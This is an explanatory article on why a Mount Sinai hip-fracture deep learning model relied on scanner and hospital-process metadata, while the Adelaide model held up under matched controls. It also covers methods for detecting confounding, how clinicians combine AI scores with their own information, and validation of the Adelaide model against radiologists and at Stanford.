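### How much 411 films can show

The 411 films in the fully matched set came from 186 patients, while the 416 films in the set with random controls came from 275. Both sets used the same fracture films, so the difference in patient numbers came entirely from the controls. This is probably because several films of one fracture patient share almost all their metadata, so their closest matches are often several films of one other person. A few controls may also be later films of the fracture patients themselves, taken after the bone had been repaired, because the software that read the reports looked for acute fractures.

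Repeated films make the result look more precise than it is. Rentroia-Pacheco and colleagues advise keeping only one record per person when testing a model on this kind of sample, because including someone more than once can bias the result. Badgeley and colleagues treated each film as independent when they calculated their confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.58. A rough calculation from the patient totals suggests that the 207 fracture films came from about 75 people. If each patient's extra films added no information, the top of the interval would rise to about 0.6.

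The fall from 0.77 to 0.52 is too large for repeated films to explain. The fall to 0.67 after matching on patient variables is less certain, although Badgeley and colleagues report a p-value of 0.003, which means a difference this large would be very unlikely if matching had no effect. Their test assumed that the sets being compared had no films in common, but they shared all the fracture films. This makes the test somewhat too cautious, which offsets part of the problem with repeated films.

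The guesswork in filling in missing metadata cannot easily explain why the AUC fell so far. The department was unknown for about a third of all the films, and the team's rule counted two films with no recorded department as a perfect match, even if one came from the emergency department and the other from a clinic. Mistakes like this loosen the matching, which leaves some of the original link between metadata and fracture in place. A model that relies on metadata should then still do better than chance, so the guesswork would tend to keep the AUC up.

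Other methods avoid discarding most of the test films. *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding* (Chaibub Neto, 2018) points out that matching leaves fewer people to train and test a model on, and proposes shuffling the labels instead. Labels are shuffled only among patients with the same value of the confounder, such as those X-rayed on the same scanner. This preserves the link between scanner and fracture but destroys the link between fracture and the rest of the image. If the model does no better with the true labels than with the shuffled ones, it has learned only the confounder. But with a long list of variables, few patients would match on all of them, so the groups would have to be defined more loosely than the matches at Mount Sinai.

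*Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models* describes two tests that need only a finished model's predictions. The null hypothesis of the first is that a confounder has no influence on the predictions, and that of the second is that the confounder explains everything the model gets right. The second test would be more informative at Mount Sinai, because the matched test could not distinguish a very weak fracture signal from none.

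A newer method edits the image. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a system that alters the findings in real chest X-rays while keeping the images realistic, and radiologists checked that the changes were accurate. Its results indicate that leading chest models may use one disease as a proxy for another that often accompanies it. An equivalent test for hips would add a fracture to an X-ray of an intact hip and check whether the model's score rose. The patient, the scanner and everything else would stay the same, so nobody could argue that the controls were too hard. The main weakness would be that the artificial fracture might not look realistic.

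### From one model to deep learning in general

The title *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* is broader than the matching experiment supports. Only the final logistic regression was trained to predict fracture. The experiment shows that this classifier relied on metadata when applied to films from one health system, but not what a network would do if all its layers were trained on large, detailed images of the hip.

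For comparison, Badgeley and colleagues applied the same kind of test to the Adelaide model. Its AUC stayed at 0.99, although they had fewer variables to match on. So a fracture detector can still perform well when its controls resemble its cases.

However, networks trained more thoroughly than the Mount Sinai model also use shortcuts. Zech and colleagues' pneumonia models are one example. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-world Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites another, a network that detected pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors often treat this condition by inserting a drain, a tube that removes air from the chest, so a film with a drain usually shows a patient who has already been diagnosed. The network had an AUC of 0.940 on films with drains and 0.770 on films without them. It had evidently learned to use the drain, but unlike the Mount Sinai model, it still performed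 moderately well without its shortcut.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists more shortcuts from other kinds of imaging, including the maker of an MRI scanner and the ink surgeons use to mark skin. Together, these cases make it plausible that a hip model could rely on the scanner even if its developers had used better images and more fractures. The extent of that reliance has to be measured for each model, and there is still no agreed way to do so. Glocker, Jones and colleagues note in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023) that it remains unclear how to establish whether a model uses information it has encoded. They tried several approaches on chest X-rays, including resampling the test set, to study differences in performance by race and sex.

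Some developers now test how well metadata alone predicts fractures. *Reliability- and Anatomy-Consistency-Aware Multimodal Learning for Robust Fracture Classification from Bangladeshi Radiographs* (2026) describes a model that combines X-rays of various bones with metadata such as age, sex and bone type. Bone type predicted the fracture label better than any other metadata, and the researchers warn that it may have exaggerated the benefit of adding metadata to the images. They ran the model again without bone type. But their data did not identify patients, so X-rays of the same person may have been in both the training and test sets, and they had no X-rays from a second source to test the model on.

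The choice of variables to match is the part of the Mount Sinai experiment that applies most easily to other models. Badgeley and colleagues observe that developers who balance fracture and non-fracture films usually pick the non-fracture films at random, and that the rest match on demographics. If the team had matched only on age and sex, it would have reported an AUC of 0.76 and found nothing wrong.

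## Combining the model's output with clinical information

Matching made the metadata useless for distinguishing films with fractures from those without. In another experiment, Badgeley and colleagues instead gave the metadata directly to a model and measured how much the X-ray added.

### Predicting fractures without the X-ray

Badgeley and colleagues fitted logistic regressions to the ten image numbers, the patient variables and the hospital process variables, separately and in combination:

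| Information used | AUC for fracture (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Image | 0.78 (0.74–0.81) |
| Patient variables | 0.79 (0.75–0.82) |
| Process variables | 0.89 (0.87–0.91) |
| Patient and process variables | 0.87 (0.85–0.89) |
| Image and patient variables | 0.86 (0.83–0.89) |
| Image, patient and process variables | 0.91 (0.90–0.93) |

The process model used no image or patient information, but it performed much better than the image-only model. Adding the image to the process variables did not improve performance (p = 0.97).

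Adding the patient variables to the process variables lowered the AUC from 0.89 to 0.87. The paper's main text gives no reason. Extra variables can make a model worse on new films if it learns chance patterns in training, which is more likely when there are few fractures to learn from. Missing values may also have contributed, because the team ignored them in some analyses and filled them in for others. The drop is small, but it affects how useful the image looks, because the full model's AUC of 0.91 is 0.04 higher than that of the patient and process variables together, but only 0.02 higher than that of the process variables alone.

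The image looks more useful on another measure, the area under the precision-recall curve. This is roughly the share of flagged films that have a fracture label, averaged over cut-offs. Guessing would score about 0.03 here. In the 2018 preprint, Badgeley and colleagues report 0.11 for the image, 0.14 for the patient and process variables, and 0.40 for all of these combined.

It is surprising that the image added anything to the metadata, since the image model did no better than chance on fully matched patients. If the image held no information beyond the metadata, adding it should have made no difference. One possible explanation is that the image filled gaps in the records, such as a missing department. Another is that the metadata helped the regression extract information from the image. If one of the ten numbers from the image reflects both the scanner and the bone, a model that also has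 the scanner's name can subtract the scanner's effect, which an image-only model can't do. In that case, the ten numbers did contain some information about the fracture. The published results don't show which explanation is right.

### A simulated clinician

In practice, a doctor would probably weigh the model's score along with the fall, the pain and whatever else she knew. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this with Naive Bayes, a statistical method that multiplies the odds of a fracture by a factor for each piece of evidence. It assumes the pieces of evidence are independent both among patients with fractures and among patients without. The team argues that a doctor who doesn't know how a model works could not correct for any overlap between its score and her own information.

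An invented example shows what can go wrong. Suppose 3% of patients sent for a hip X-ray have a fracture, which is odds of 3 to 97, and a recent fall multiplies the odds by 4. A patient who has fallen then has odds of 12 to 97, or a risk of 11%. If the model scores her X-ray as "fracture", and that result also multiplies the odds by 4, the doctor calculates odds of 48 to 97, or a risk of 33%.

If the model has found a crack in the bone, the 33% estimate is right. But if the score only reflects signs in the image that the patient had fallen, the doctor has counted the fall twice and the risk is still 11%. She might order an unnecessary MRI. A doctor can also underestimate the risk if she has already taken a routine order as a good sign and is then reassured by a low score that reflects only that order.

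For comparison, the team used joint models, which had the image numbers and the metadata together and could learn how they overlapped. The counts and precision-recall areas below come from the preprint:

| Information and method | AUC | Precision-recall area | Fracture films flagged (of 207) | Other films flagged (of 5,763) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image and patient variables, Naive Bayes | 0.84 | 0.22 | 160 | 999 |
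| Image and patient variables, joint model | 0.86 | 0.24 | 161 | 966 |
| All information, Naive Bayes | 0.90 | 0.33 | 169 | 794 |
| All information, joint model | 0.91 | 0.40 | 172 | 853 |

The joint models had higher AUCs, but the differences, though statistically significant (p = 0.01 and p = 0.004), were tiny. With all the information, the joint model correctly ranked about one more pair of fracture and non-fracture films in every hundred. At the chosen cut-offs, it flagged three more fracture films but raised 59 more false alarms. Adding the image score increased the simulated clinician's AUC from 0.79 to 0.84 with patient variables and from 0.87 to 0.90 with all the metadata.

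AUC is a poor measure of double counting, though. In the invented example, counting the fall twice raises the estimate for everyone who has fallen, but these patients already ranked above the others, so the AUC does not change. But a doctor who orders an MRI whenever the risk exceeds 20% would scan all of them instead of none. Comparing the predicted risks with the actual fracture rates would have been a better test.

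Overlap between the image and the metadata cannot account for all of the gap between the joint model and Naive Bayes. The joint model used ten numbers from the image, while Naive Bayes used only the image model's single score. Naive Bayes also treats the metadata variables as independent of each other, so even without an image it would count the scanner's model and maker as two separate pieces of evidence.

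The simulated clinician also differs from a real one in important ways. It doesn't view the X-ray or examine the patient's hip. But it has learned from thousands of past cases how strongly each recorded fact is associated with fracture, and it never ignores or overweights the model's output.

### How radiologists use the extra information

An experiment with 227 radiologists suggests that the independence assumption was a good guess. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked them to read chest X-rays under four conditions, with or without an AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. They measured accuracy against the pooled opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

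The clinical history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%. The AI's predictions did not significantly reduce it, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a disease was absent, but made the error worse when it was unsure.

To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to their own judgement and to the AI when they updated their assessments. A perfect reasoner would give a weight of 1 to her own judgement and 1 to whatever the AI adds to it. The radiologists gave about 0.88 to their own judgement and 0.26 to the AI. Their behaviour best fit a model in which they treated the AI's prediction as independent of what they had already seen, although both came partly from the same X-ray.

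So the radiologists ignored overlap, like the Naive Bayes clinician, but gave the AI much less weight. With their weights, the doctor in the invented example would end up at about 19% instead of 33%, which is still too high. Ignoring overlap can explain the harm, but giving the AI too little weight can't explain it by itself, because someone who underuses good advice still moves in the right direction.

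In this experiment the AI and the radiologist shared an image, whereas the overlap at Mount Sinai would be between the score and the patient's record, so the experiment doesn't test exactly the same problem. If the chest AI had mostly repeated the clinical history, its predictions should have been less useful to radiologists who had the history. Agarwal and colleagues found no clear sign of this.

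Results are more favourable in studies of fracture detection. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, a meta-analysis of 17 studies, found that AI assistance raised sensitivity from 73% to 87%. Specificity was almost unchanged at 94% and 95%, and junior doctors gained the most.

But double counting can't occur in some reader studies, because the readers see no clinical information. This was true of the seven radiologists in *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* and the physicians in *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*. If a reader doesn't know that a patient fell, a score that partly reflects the fall gives her new information.

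In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) show mathematically how an AI's effect on human decisions depends on overlap, the share of the AI's information that is redundant for the human. They assume the human treats the AI's information as independent of their own. With little overlap, even a weak AI helps. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes decisions worse and only a strong one improves them. With high overlap, it is never best to show the human the AI's output, and either the human or the AI should decide alone.

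A model like the one from Mount Sinai would use much of the same information as the emergency doctor who recorded the fall and marked the order as urgent. It would share less information with a radiologist who saw only the film.

One way to limit the harm is to hide predictions that are likely to mislead. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports a test of this with 259 clinicians, who read each patient's case before seeing any AI scores for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. Hiding some of the scores reduced the overall harm from relying too much on the AI, but it increased missed diagnoses. That would be a bad tradeoff for hip fractures, because a missed fracture usually does more harm than an extra scan.

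### When using context is a fault

Badgeley and colleagues argue that a fully autonomous system can benefit from patient and process variables, and that it doesn't matter whether anyone knows the system is using them. Doctors, too, read images better when they know the clinical background. If the only aim is to sort one hospital's patients by risk, the priority of the X-ray order is useful information and the model should not ignore it.

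The hip fracture researchers consider it undesirable for an advisory tool to make hidden use of clinical information the doctor already has, because the doctor can't tell how much of the score is new. In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) describe such models as looking over the clinician's shoulder. They trained models on 42.9 million hospital admissions using demographics, admission details and first-day charges, with no test results, vital signs or notes. The models predicted death in hospital with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.95 for a published model that used full records from two hospitals.

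Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues accept that such predictions can be valuable, but warn that they depend on what clinicians have already done. In one example, a doctor suspects a serious condition and orders a test, which comes back normal. The doctor rules the condition out, but the model still rates the patient as high risk because the test was ordered. Similarly, a hip model that responds to urgency could rate a patient as high risk even when the X-ray shows no fracture. A doctor who wanted a second opinion on the bone would then be getting back her own earlier suspicion.

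They also distinguish diagnosis from prognosis. A prognosis naturally reflects clinicians' actions because it depends partly on the care the patient will receive, but whether a bone is broken doesn't depend on what clinicians ordered. This is a good reason to hold a fracture detector to a stricter standard than a model that predicts the length of a hospital stay.

The case for letting a model use hidden context is weakest when the model is moved to a new setting. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, discuss a widely studied model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developer reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but an external validation found 0.63. In another study, its AUC was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when the researchers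 counted only predictions made before there were signs that staff were planning treatment. The AUC of an updated version fell much less under a similar restriction, from a range of 0.82 to 0.92 to a range of 0.80 to 0.90, so each model needs to be tested separately.

Yang and colleagues propose that hospitals ask whether the information a model relies on is available when they need the prediction, and whether the model still works when conditions change. The first question matters less for hip fractures, because nobody X-rays a hip until there is a reason to. The second applies fully, including to autonomous systems. If a hospital replaces its scanners or starts marking every emergency order as urgent, the meaning of the signals changes, and staff who don't know that the model depends on them won't think to check it.

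Badgeley and colleagues would rather give a model the metadata openly, so that its output can show separately how much of the risk comes from the image and how much from the patient's circumstances. For example, if a doctor could see how much the model had added to a woman's risk because she was past menopause, the doctor could adjust that figure for hormone replacement therapy. This only works if the image part is free of hidden metadata, and the Mount Sinai image numbers were not.

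Developers can also measure what a model's score adds to what a doctor already knows. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) did this for five chest X-ray models and found that all of them added information beyond the radiologists' reports. One used Inception-v3, the same network design as the Mount Sinai model, but its developers had trained it further on chest X-rays.

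Using metadata openly has its own problem, because hospital records are often wrong or incomplete. *Reliability- and Anatomy-Consistency-Aware Multimodal Learning for Robust Fracture Classification from Bangladeshi Radiographs* therefore compared its combined model with image-only and metadata-only versions, and deliberately corrupted the metadata to test the model's robustness.

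## Why the Adelaide model passed the same test

The Adelaide model's AUC was 0.99 with both random and fully matched controls. Badgeley and colleagues conclude that this model, unlike their own, did not depend on metadata, and they credit its training data and design. Two of its developers, William Gale and Luke Oakden-Rayner, also co-wrote the Mount Sinai study. The conclusion is probably mostly right, but the matched test is weaker evidence for it than it looks, and the comparison can't show which difference between the two systems mattered.

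### From a hospital archive to a fracture score

Gale, Carneiro and colleagues (2017) describe a chain of four networks in *Detecting hip fractures with radiologist-level performance using deep neural networks*. The team started with all the pelvic X-rays the Royal Adelaide Hospital took between 2005 and 2015, on a wide variety of equipment. An examination often includes other images, such as side views of the hip or films of the chest and spine, so the first network picks out the frontal views of the pelvis.

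The second network finds the neck of the thigh bone on each side and crops a 1,024-by-1,024-pixel square around it. The original films are more than 3,000 pixels wide and high, so the crop removes most of the image but keeps the hip in full detail. The third network excludes hips that contain metal, because the team regarded fractures in repaired hips as a separate diagnostic problem.

These three networks are small, and a radiologist annotated the training images for each in less than an hour. The cropping network was trained on only 300 cases, and when tested on 440 new ones, 97% of its crops included the ball of the joint and the two bony bumps below the neck. The metal filter removed many images. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues later counted 69,344 hips in the archive's 34,672 frontal films, and 18,981 of those hips had implants.

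The fourth network classifies the cropped hip. It is a DenseNet, a convolutional network with many extra connections that carry the output of earlier layers directly to later ones. It has 172 layers, but each is narrow, so the network has only 1.4 million adjustable numbers. Gale and colleagues trained every layer on hip X-rays instead of starting from a network trained on photographs. They also gave the network a second task of predicting whether a fracture lay inside or outside the joint capsule, which was meant to make it learn about the location of the break.

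They also varied the training images by shifting, rotating and skewing them slightly, and by histogram matching, which adjusts an image's pixel values so that their distribution resembles that of another image. Each technique raised the AUC by about 0.01 on the validation set, the images they used to choose between designs.

The training set had 45,492 images, each showing one hip, and about 12% of the patients had a fracture. The validation set had 4,432 images, and the test set had 3,354, with 348 fractures. No patient appeared in more than one set. All the test images came from the emergency department, which the team considered the hardest setting.

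### Finding the mislabelled fractures

Gale and colleagues took their initial labels from the orthopaedic surgeons' records and a keyword search of the radiology reports. Any case that appeared in neither counted as negative. A radiologist checked the test set by hand, using all the available information, and found that about 95% of these initial labels were correct.

The labelling errors are more serious than they sound because most were fractures labelled negative, and only 19% of the patients in the test set had a fracture. The first labels could therefore have missed around a quarter of the fractures.

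To find the wrong labels without rereading the whole archive, the team trained a network on the flawed labels. A radiologist then reviewed its false positives, the cases it scored as fractures despite a negative label, and corrected any labels that were wrong. The team repeated this several times and finished with one review of the false negatives. Accuracy on the test set rose to more than 99.9%, and the radiologist labelled only 3,371 cases, or 7.4% of the data.

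This method can't catch a fracture when the label and the network's prediction are both negative. In the training set, such cases would have stayed labelled negative. They matter less in the test set, because the radiologist reviewed every image there.

On the test set, the finished model had an AUC of 0.994. At one cut-off it found 92% of the fractures, and 97% of the hips it flagged were broken. At a lower cut-off the figures were 95% and 92%. Gale and colleagues estimated from the original radiology reports that the hospital's radiologists had found 97% of the fractures and that 93% of their positive findings were correct. They meant this as an upper limit on human performance from the frontal film alone, since the radiologists could often also see side views, clinical notes or follow-up scans.

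### What the matched test could detect

The 95% confidence interval for the Adelaide model was 0.99 to 1.0 with random controls and 0.98 to 1.0 with fully matched ones, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). The paper's main text says only that the Mount Sinai data allowed matching on additional symptoms and hospital process variables. It doesn't list the variables that Badgeley and colleagues could match on.

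The Adelaide team almost certainly did not match on the scanner, since Oakden-Rayner and colleagues write that the exact scanner models and imaging parameters "were not available in our dataset". At Mount Sinai, the AUC fell to chance only when the team matched on the scanner and the other process variables. The Adelaide model was never explicitly tested with that matching.

The department could not have made a difference either, because every test image came from the emergency department. In one way this makes the original AUC of 0.994 more impressive, since a model that could only tell emergency films from clinic films would have scored 0.5. But it also means that the later matching of controls had less confounding to remove.

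In their 2018 preprint, Badgeley and colleagues attribute the result to differences in modelling, a shorter set of matching variables, and weaker links between those variables and fracture. In the equivalent sentence of the published version, they mention only training data and modelling strategy, although the other two points appear later. The preprint's wording is better because almost any model would pass when the matching variables are few and weakly linked to fracture.

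### Two hips from the same patient

Gale and colleagues' image preparation provides a stronger test than the matching, because each film normally supplied two images, one of each hip. A patient with one broken hip therefore usually contributed an unbroken hip to the same test set. The two images share the scanner, department, order priority, waiting time and patient's age, whether or not anyone recorded these details.

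Suppose a model could identify every patient with a fracture from scanner, patient and workflow signals, but could not detect the fracture itself. It would give both hips of each fracture patient the same high score. In the later Adelaide validation set, about 84% of films supplied both hips, and the rest supplied only one because the metal filter had removed the other. If the same was true of the 2017 test set, around 290 of its roughly 3,000 unbroken hips belonged to fracture patients. The model would rank every other unbroken hip below the broken ones but would do no better than chance on these 290, giving an AUC of about 0.95. It could reach 0.994 only if the test set included no more than about 36 such hips.

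The real model's AUC of 0.994 means that it ranked about 6,300 pairs of broken and unbroken hips in the wrong order, out of more than a million. Even if all of those mistakes involved the 290 unbroken hips of fracture patients, the model's AUC for telling broken hips from those 290 would still be about 0.94. Metadata can't account for that result, because both groups of hips belong to the same people and were X-rayed on the same machines.

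The matched test may have done something similar by accident. Few controls could match a fracture case's metadata more closely than the same patient's other hip. If Badgeley and colleagues allowed such pairs, they matched many cases on the scanner without knowing which scanner it was. They don't say in the paper's main text whether they allowed them.

None of this proves that the model relies on the crack itself. A broken hip may also differ from the other hip in leg position or in swelling around the joint, but those differences come from the injury, not the hospital's routine. The Adelaide model may also have used some information about the scanner without needing it. If images from one machine all scored a little higher than images from another, an AUC this close to 1 would hardly change. Such shifts would matter more at another hospital. At Stanford the model needed a very different cut-off,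 although nobody has traced that to the scanner.

### Two systems with little in common

| | Mount Sinai model | Adelaide model |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 17,587 whole films | 45,492 single hips |
| Fractures in training data | 572 (3% of films) | 4,861 (11% of hips), by the 2022 count |
| Source of training patients | emergency, wards and clinics | emergency, wards and clinics |
| Source of test patients | emergency, wards and clinics | emergency only |
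| Labels | software that read the reports | surgical records and reports, with repeated expert review |
| What counted as a fracture | any fracture reported for the examination | a fracture of that hip |
| Image given to the network | whole film, 299 × 299 pixels | crop of the hip, 1,024 × 1,024 pixels |
| Training | network fixed after training on photographs; only the final step fitted to fractures | all layers trained on hip X-rays |
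| Matching variables | five patient variables and many process variables, including scanner | fewer, apparently without scanner |
| AUC, random controls | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| AUC, fully matched controls | 0.52 | 0.99 |

Badgeley and colleagues compare fracture rates of 12% and 3%, but Gale and colleagues' 12% is a share of patients. The fairer figure is the 11% of hip images that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report for a slightly revised development set of 45,786 images. Either way, the Adelaide model had about eight times as many fractures to learn from, which is a good reason to expect it to recognise them better. The difference explains less fully why the Mount Sinai model could no longer detect fractures after matching, since 572 examples should have been enough to learn what a badly displaced fracture looks like, though perhaps not a fine crack.

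The difference in patients is smaller than Badgeley and colleagues suggest. They contrast emergency patients in Australia with a mixture of emergency patients, inpatients and outpatients in New York, but that contrast holds only for the test sets. Only 47% of the films in the Adelaide development set came from the emergency department. The Adelaide model could therefore have learned what an emergency film looks like and used that as a sign of fracture. Because its test set contained only emergency patients, the test could not have shown whether it did.

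They also point to differences in health care. Only 4% of Mount Sinai's emergency patients had a fracture, possibly because Americans who can't afford care elsewhere bring long-standing complaints to the emergency department. In that mix of patients, an urgent order or a recorded fall is a strong clue to who has a broken hip, and Badgeley and colleagues found stronger links between hospital process variables and fracture at Mount Sinai. A network gains less from a weak shortcut, so this difference could explain part of the Adelaide result. But the difference lies in the hospitals, so it gives no assurance that the same Adelaide design would pass the test if trained on New York films.

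Better labels must have helped too, but the relabelling process suggests that they were not decisive. The early Adelaide networks trained on labels that may have missed a quarter of the fractures, yet they still recognised enough of the missed fractures for relabelling to work. If they had learned only the mistakes in the labels, their false positives would not have helped the radiologist correct them.

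Cropping removes the corners of the film, where technicians put their markers, along with any borders or padding. Badgeley and colleagues think this may have reduced the influence of non-biological signals. It can't have removed all of them, because a crop of the hip keeps the film's contrast, sharpness and grain. The crop also shows an old patient's thin bones.

Cropping also preserves detail. If the hip takes up a third of a film's width and height, shrinking the film to 299 by 299 pixels leaves about 100 by 100 for the hip. The Adelaide network had about a hundred times as many pixels for the same area. Badgeley and colleagues consider this another likely reason for the network's success.

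All of these differences were present at once, so the AUCs of 0.52 and 0.99 don't show how much any one of them contributed. Training each team's design on the other team's films would at least have separated the effect of the data from that of the method, but Badgeley and colleagues report no such experiment. They took the Adelaide model's existing predictions and changed only the choice of controls.

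### Changing fewer things at a time

Gale and colleagues compared the DenseNet with other networks trained on the same hips, including some that had been pretrained on other images and needed smaller inputs. The pretrained networks had an AUC 0.035 lower than the DenseNet's on the validation set. So even these networks, when trained on the Adelaide data, had an AUC far above Mount Sinai's 0.78.

The 0.035 loss doesn't isolate the effect of resolution, because the network's design and earlier training also changed. A plain ten-layer network trained on the same data was also 0.035 worse than the DenseNet, and Gale and colleagues don't mention shrinking the images for it. The loss could therefore have come from the network design, the resolution or both.

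Some direct evidence on cropping also comes from Kazi and colleagues, whose results Gale and colleagues compare with their own. Kazi and colleagues built several models from 669 frontal pelvic X-rays and tested them on 270 hips. The baseline model was 81% accurate, a version that learned where to zoom in reached 84%, and a version that relied on a person to mark the femoral neck reached 88%. Directing a network to the right region seems to help, although the gap between the last two is only about 11 hips. It is unclear from these figures whether it helps by removing shortcuts or simply by making the fracture larger.

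A model from Taiwan shows that a high score does not require cropping. In *Application of a deep learning algorithm for detection and visualization*, Cheng, Ho and colleagues (2019) used whole pelvic films because doctors are more used to them. They removed the labels from the images and shrank each film from more than 2,100 pixels across to 512 by 512. They trained a DenseNet on films from a trauma registry, which included 1,975 patients with hip fractures and 1,630 without. On 100 new films, half of them with fractures, the model's AUC was 0.98. It flagged 49 of the 50 fractures but also 8 of the 50 films without one.

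This model's input was more like that of the Mount Sinai model than that of the Adelaide model. But like the Adelaide model, it had thousands of fractures to learn from, or nearly that many, labels that a doctor had checked, and a network trained end to end on X-rays. Cheng and colleagues also found that the network's accuracy was 91% when it had first learned to recognise body parts on 25,505 limb X-rays, compared with 79% when it started from scratch. This prior training had a larger effect than any other change these teams tested on hip films, and it involved neither cropping nor resolution.

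It is less clear whether the Taiwanese model detected fractures or relied on patient characteristics, because nobody matched its controls to the fracture patients. The fracture patients were 72 years old on average, and the controls were 45. If ages in both groups were normally distributed with the spread that Cheng and colleagues report, age alone would give an AUC of about 0.85. Women also made up 58% of the fracture patients but only 32% of the controls. A network that could estimate age and sex from the pelvis would have had a strong shortcut, and the model's AUC of 0.98 is not high enough to dismiss that possibility.

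Cheng and colleagues answer this concern with heatmaps. The heatmap centred on the fracture site in 47 of the 49 fractures the model flagged. Of the other two, one pointed to the opposite hip and one to the pelvic bone. This is decent evidence that the model used the injured area, because an old patient's bones look old on both sides. Cheng and colleagues admit that the heatmaps might instead reflect the alignment of the thigh bone, or swelling and bleeding in the soft tissue. The heatmaps also don't show how much of each score came from the patient's age, because they mark where the network responds without identifying the feature that caused the response.

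In these comparisons, cropping and high resolution look helpful but not necessary. The Mount Sinai model more likely failed because none of its layers adapted to X-rays and the team then reduced their output to ten numbers. A shortage of fractures would have made this worse. Testing this explanation would require matched controls for each version of a model, which neither Gale and colleagues nor Cheng and colleagues used when comparing their designs.

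### Taking out the scanner's signal

Developers can also try to remove a known shortcut, most simply by altering the image. For example, they can cover labels or erase everything except the bone, as in the limb and knee studies described earlier. Histogram matching should reduce contrast differences between scanners, but Gale and colleagues used it to improve accuracy and did not test whether it made scanners harder to recognise.

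Badgeley and colleagues suggest adversarial training as a more thorough approach for future work. A second network is trained to predict the scanner from the first network's features, and the first is penalised whenever the prediction is right. If training succeeds, the features contain little information about the scanner.

When a scanner is linked to fracture, information about the scanner can't be fully erased from a model without damaging the fracture signal. In the imaginary hospital with two machines, the emergency machine took 100 of the 110 films with fractures but only 900 of the 1,890 without. Even a perfect fracture detector that had learned nothing about machines would reveal information about which one took a film. A film it flagged would have a 91% chance of coming from the emergency machine, compared with 48% for a film it didn't flag. Adversarial training would penalize the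 detector for this. Balancing the fracture rate across machines first would avoid the problem but require discarding films.

Adversarial training also requires the scanner's name for at least some of the training films, and so does a matched test. For archives like Adelaide's, *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes estimating the missing metadata from the images themselves. Its method, CAPRA, first trains networks to predict traits such as the patient's age group, the camera or the image quality. It then uses a small set of images with known metadata to correct the predicted probabilities, so that a prediction of 80% is right about 80% of the time. Finally, it groups the images by these estimates and checks whether the diagnostic model does worse in some groups.

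Li and colleagues tried this on photographs of the eye, photographs of skin and chest X-rays. They also used the estimated groups to adjust the training of diagnostic models, testing five existing methods on each kind of image. Accuracy in the worst-performing group rose in 14 of the 15 combinations of method and image type. But average accuracy fell in four, and with one method on chest X-rays both measures fell, so the adjustment is not a safe default.

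The approach should suit hip X-rays, because the scanner was easy to recognise at Mount Sinai. If the Adelaide team could identify the scanner used for even a few hundred films, it could estimate the rest and repeat the matched test with the scanner included. The team would need to check the estimates separately on films with and without fractures. If the appearance of a fracture affected the network's scanner estimates, the test would match fractures with controls that merely resembled them, and the model would appear to depend on the scanner when it didn't.

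## Comparison with radiologists and validation at Stanford

All the tests of the Adelaide model described so far used films from the hospital that supplied its training data. In 2022, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared the model with five radiologists on Adelaide films, and the model did better. They then tested it on films from Stanford University Medical Center in California. It ranked those films almost as well as the Adelaide ones, but it missed a quarter of the fractures at the cut-off the team had chosen in advance.

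### Reading films without the notes

The team set aside 4,577 hip images from emergency patients and randomly drew from them 200 with a fracture and 200 without. Surgery had confirmed 91% of the fractures in the larger set. To catch fractures that the first X-ray had missed, the team checked later CT and MRI scans, surgical records and death records, with at least six months of follow-up.

Thirteen clinicians read the 400 images. The main comparison used five radiologists, three of them specialists in bones and joints, who worked on the high-quality monitors that Australian standards require for diagnosis. They knew only that each patient had come to an emergency department and needed a pelvic X-ray. Radiologists don't normally work this way, as Oakden-Rayner (2021) acknowledges in *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design*, a doctoral thesis that includes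 the study's accepted manuscript. The team wanted to test how well people see fractures on an X-ray, not how well they diagnose patients.

The model gives every film a score, so its AUC is easy to calculate. A radiologist who answers yes or no has only one sensitivity and one specificity, and averaging these across radiologists understates their skill. Suppose a cautious radiologist finds 80% of fractures with a specificity of 99%, and an equally skilled colleague who diagnoses fractures more readily finds 98% with a specificity of 85%. Their average sensitivity is 89% and their average specificity is 92%, but a radiologist of the same skill with a specificity of 92% would find about 96% of fractures. The team therefore fitted a curve through the radiologists' individual results, as researchers do when they combine studies of a diagnostic test, and measured the area under it.

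The radiologists had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.969 (95% confidence interval 0.960 to 0.978), compared with 0.994 (0.988 to 0.999) for the model. Three more radiologists, who used ordinary ward monitors, reached 0.943, and five doctors from other specialties reached 0.902. At its cut-off, the model missed 9 of the 200 fractures and raised one false alarm. Every doctor missed at least 11 fractures and raised at least five false alarms.

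### How doubtful answers counted

The gap between the model and the radiologists depends partly on a scoring rule. The radiologists chose between "definitely fracture", "likely fracture, needs further imaging", "likely not a fracture, needs further imaging" and "no fracture". Only "definitely fracture" counted as a positive answer. A radiologist who chose "likely fracture, needs further imaging" for a broken hip was therefore marked wrong, even though the patient would then have had a scan that would probably have shown the break.

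The team chose this rule to estimate how often the model could spare patients a second scan. The rule is reasonable for that purpose, but it puts the radiologists at a disadvantage in a comparison of fracture detection, because they lost points for requesting a scan and the model had no option to request one.

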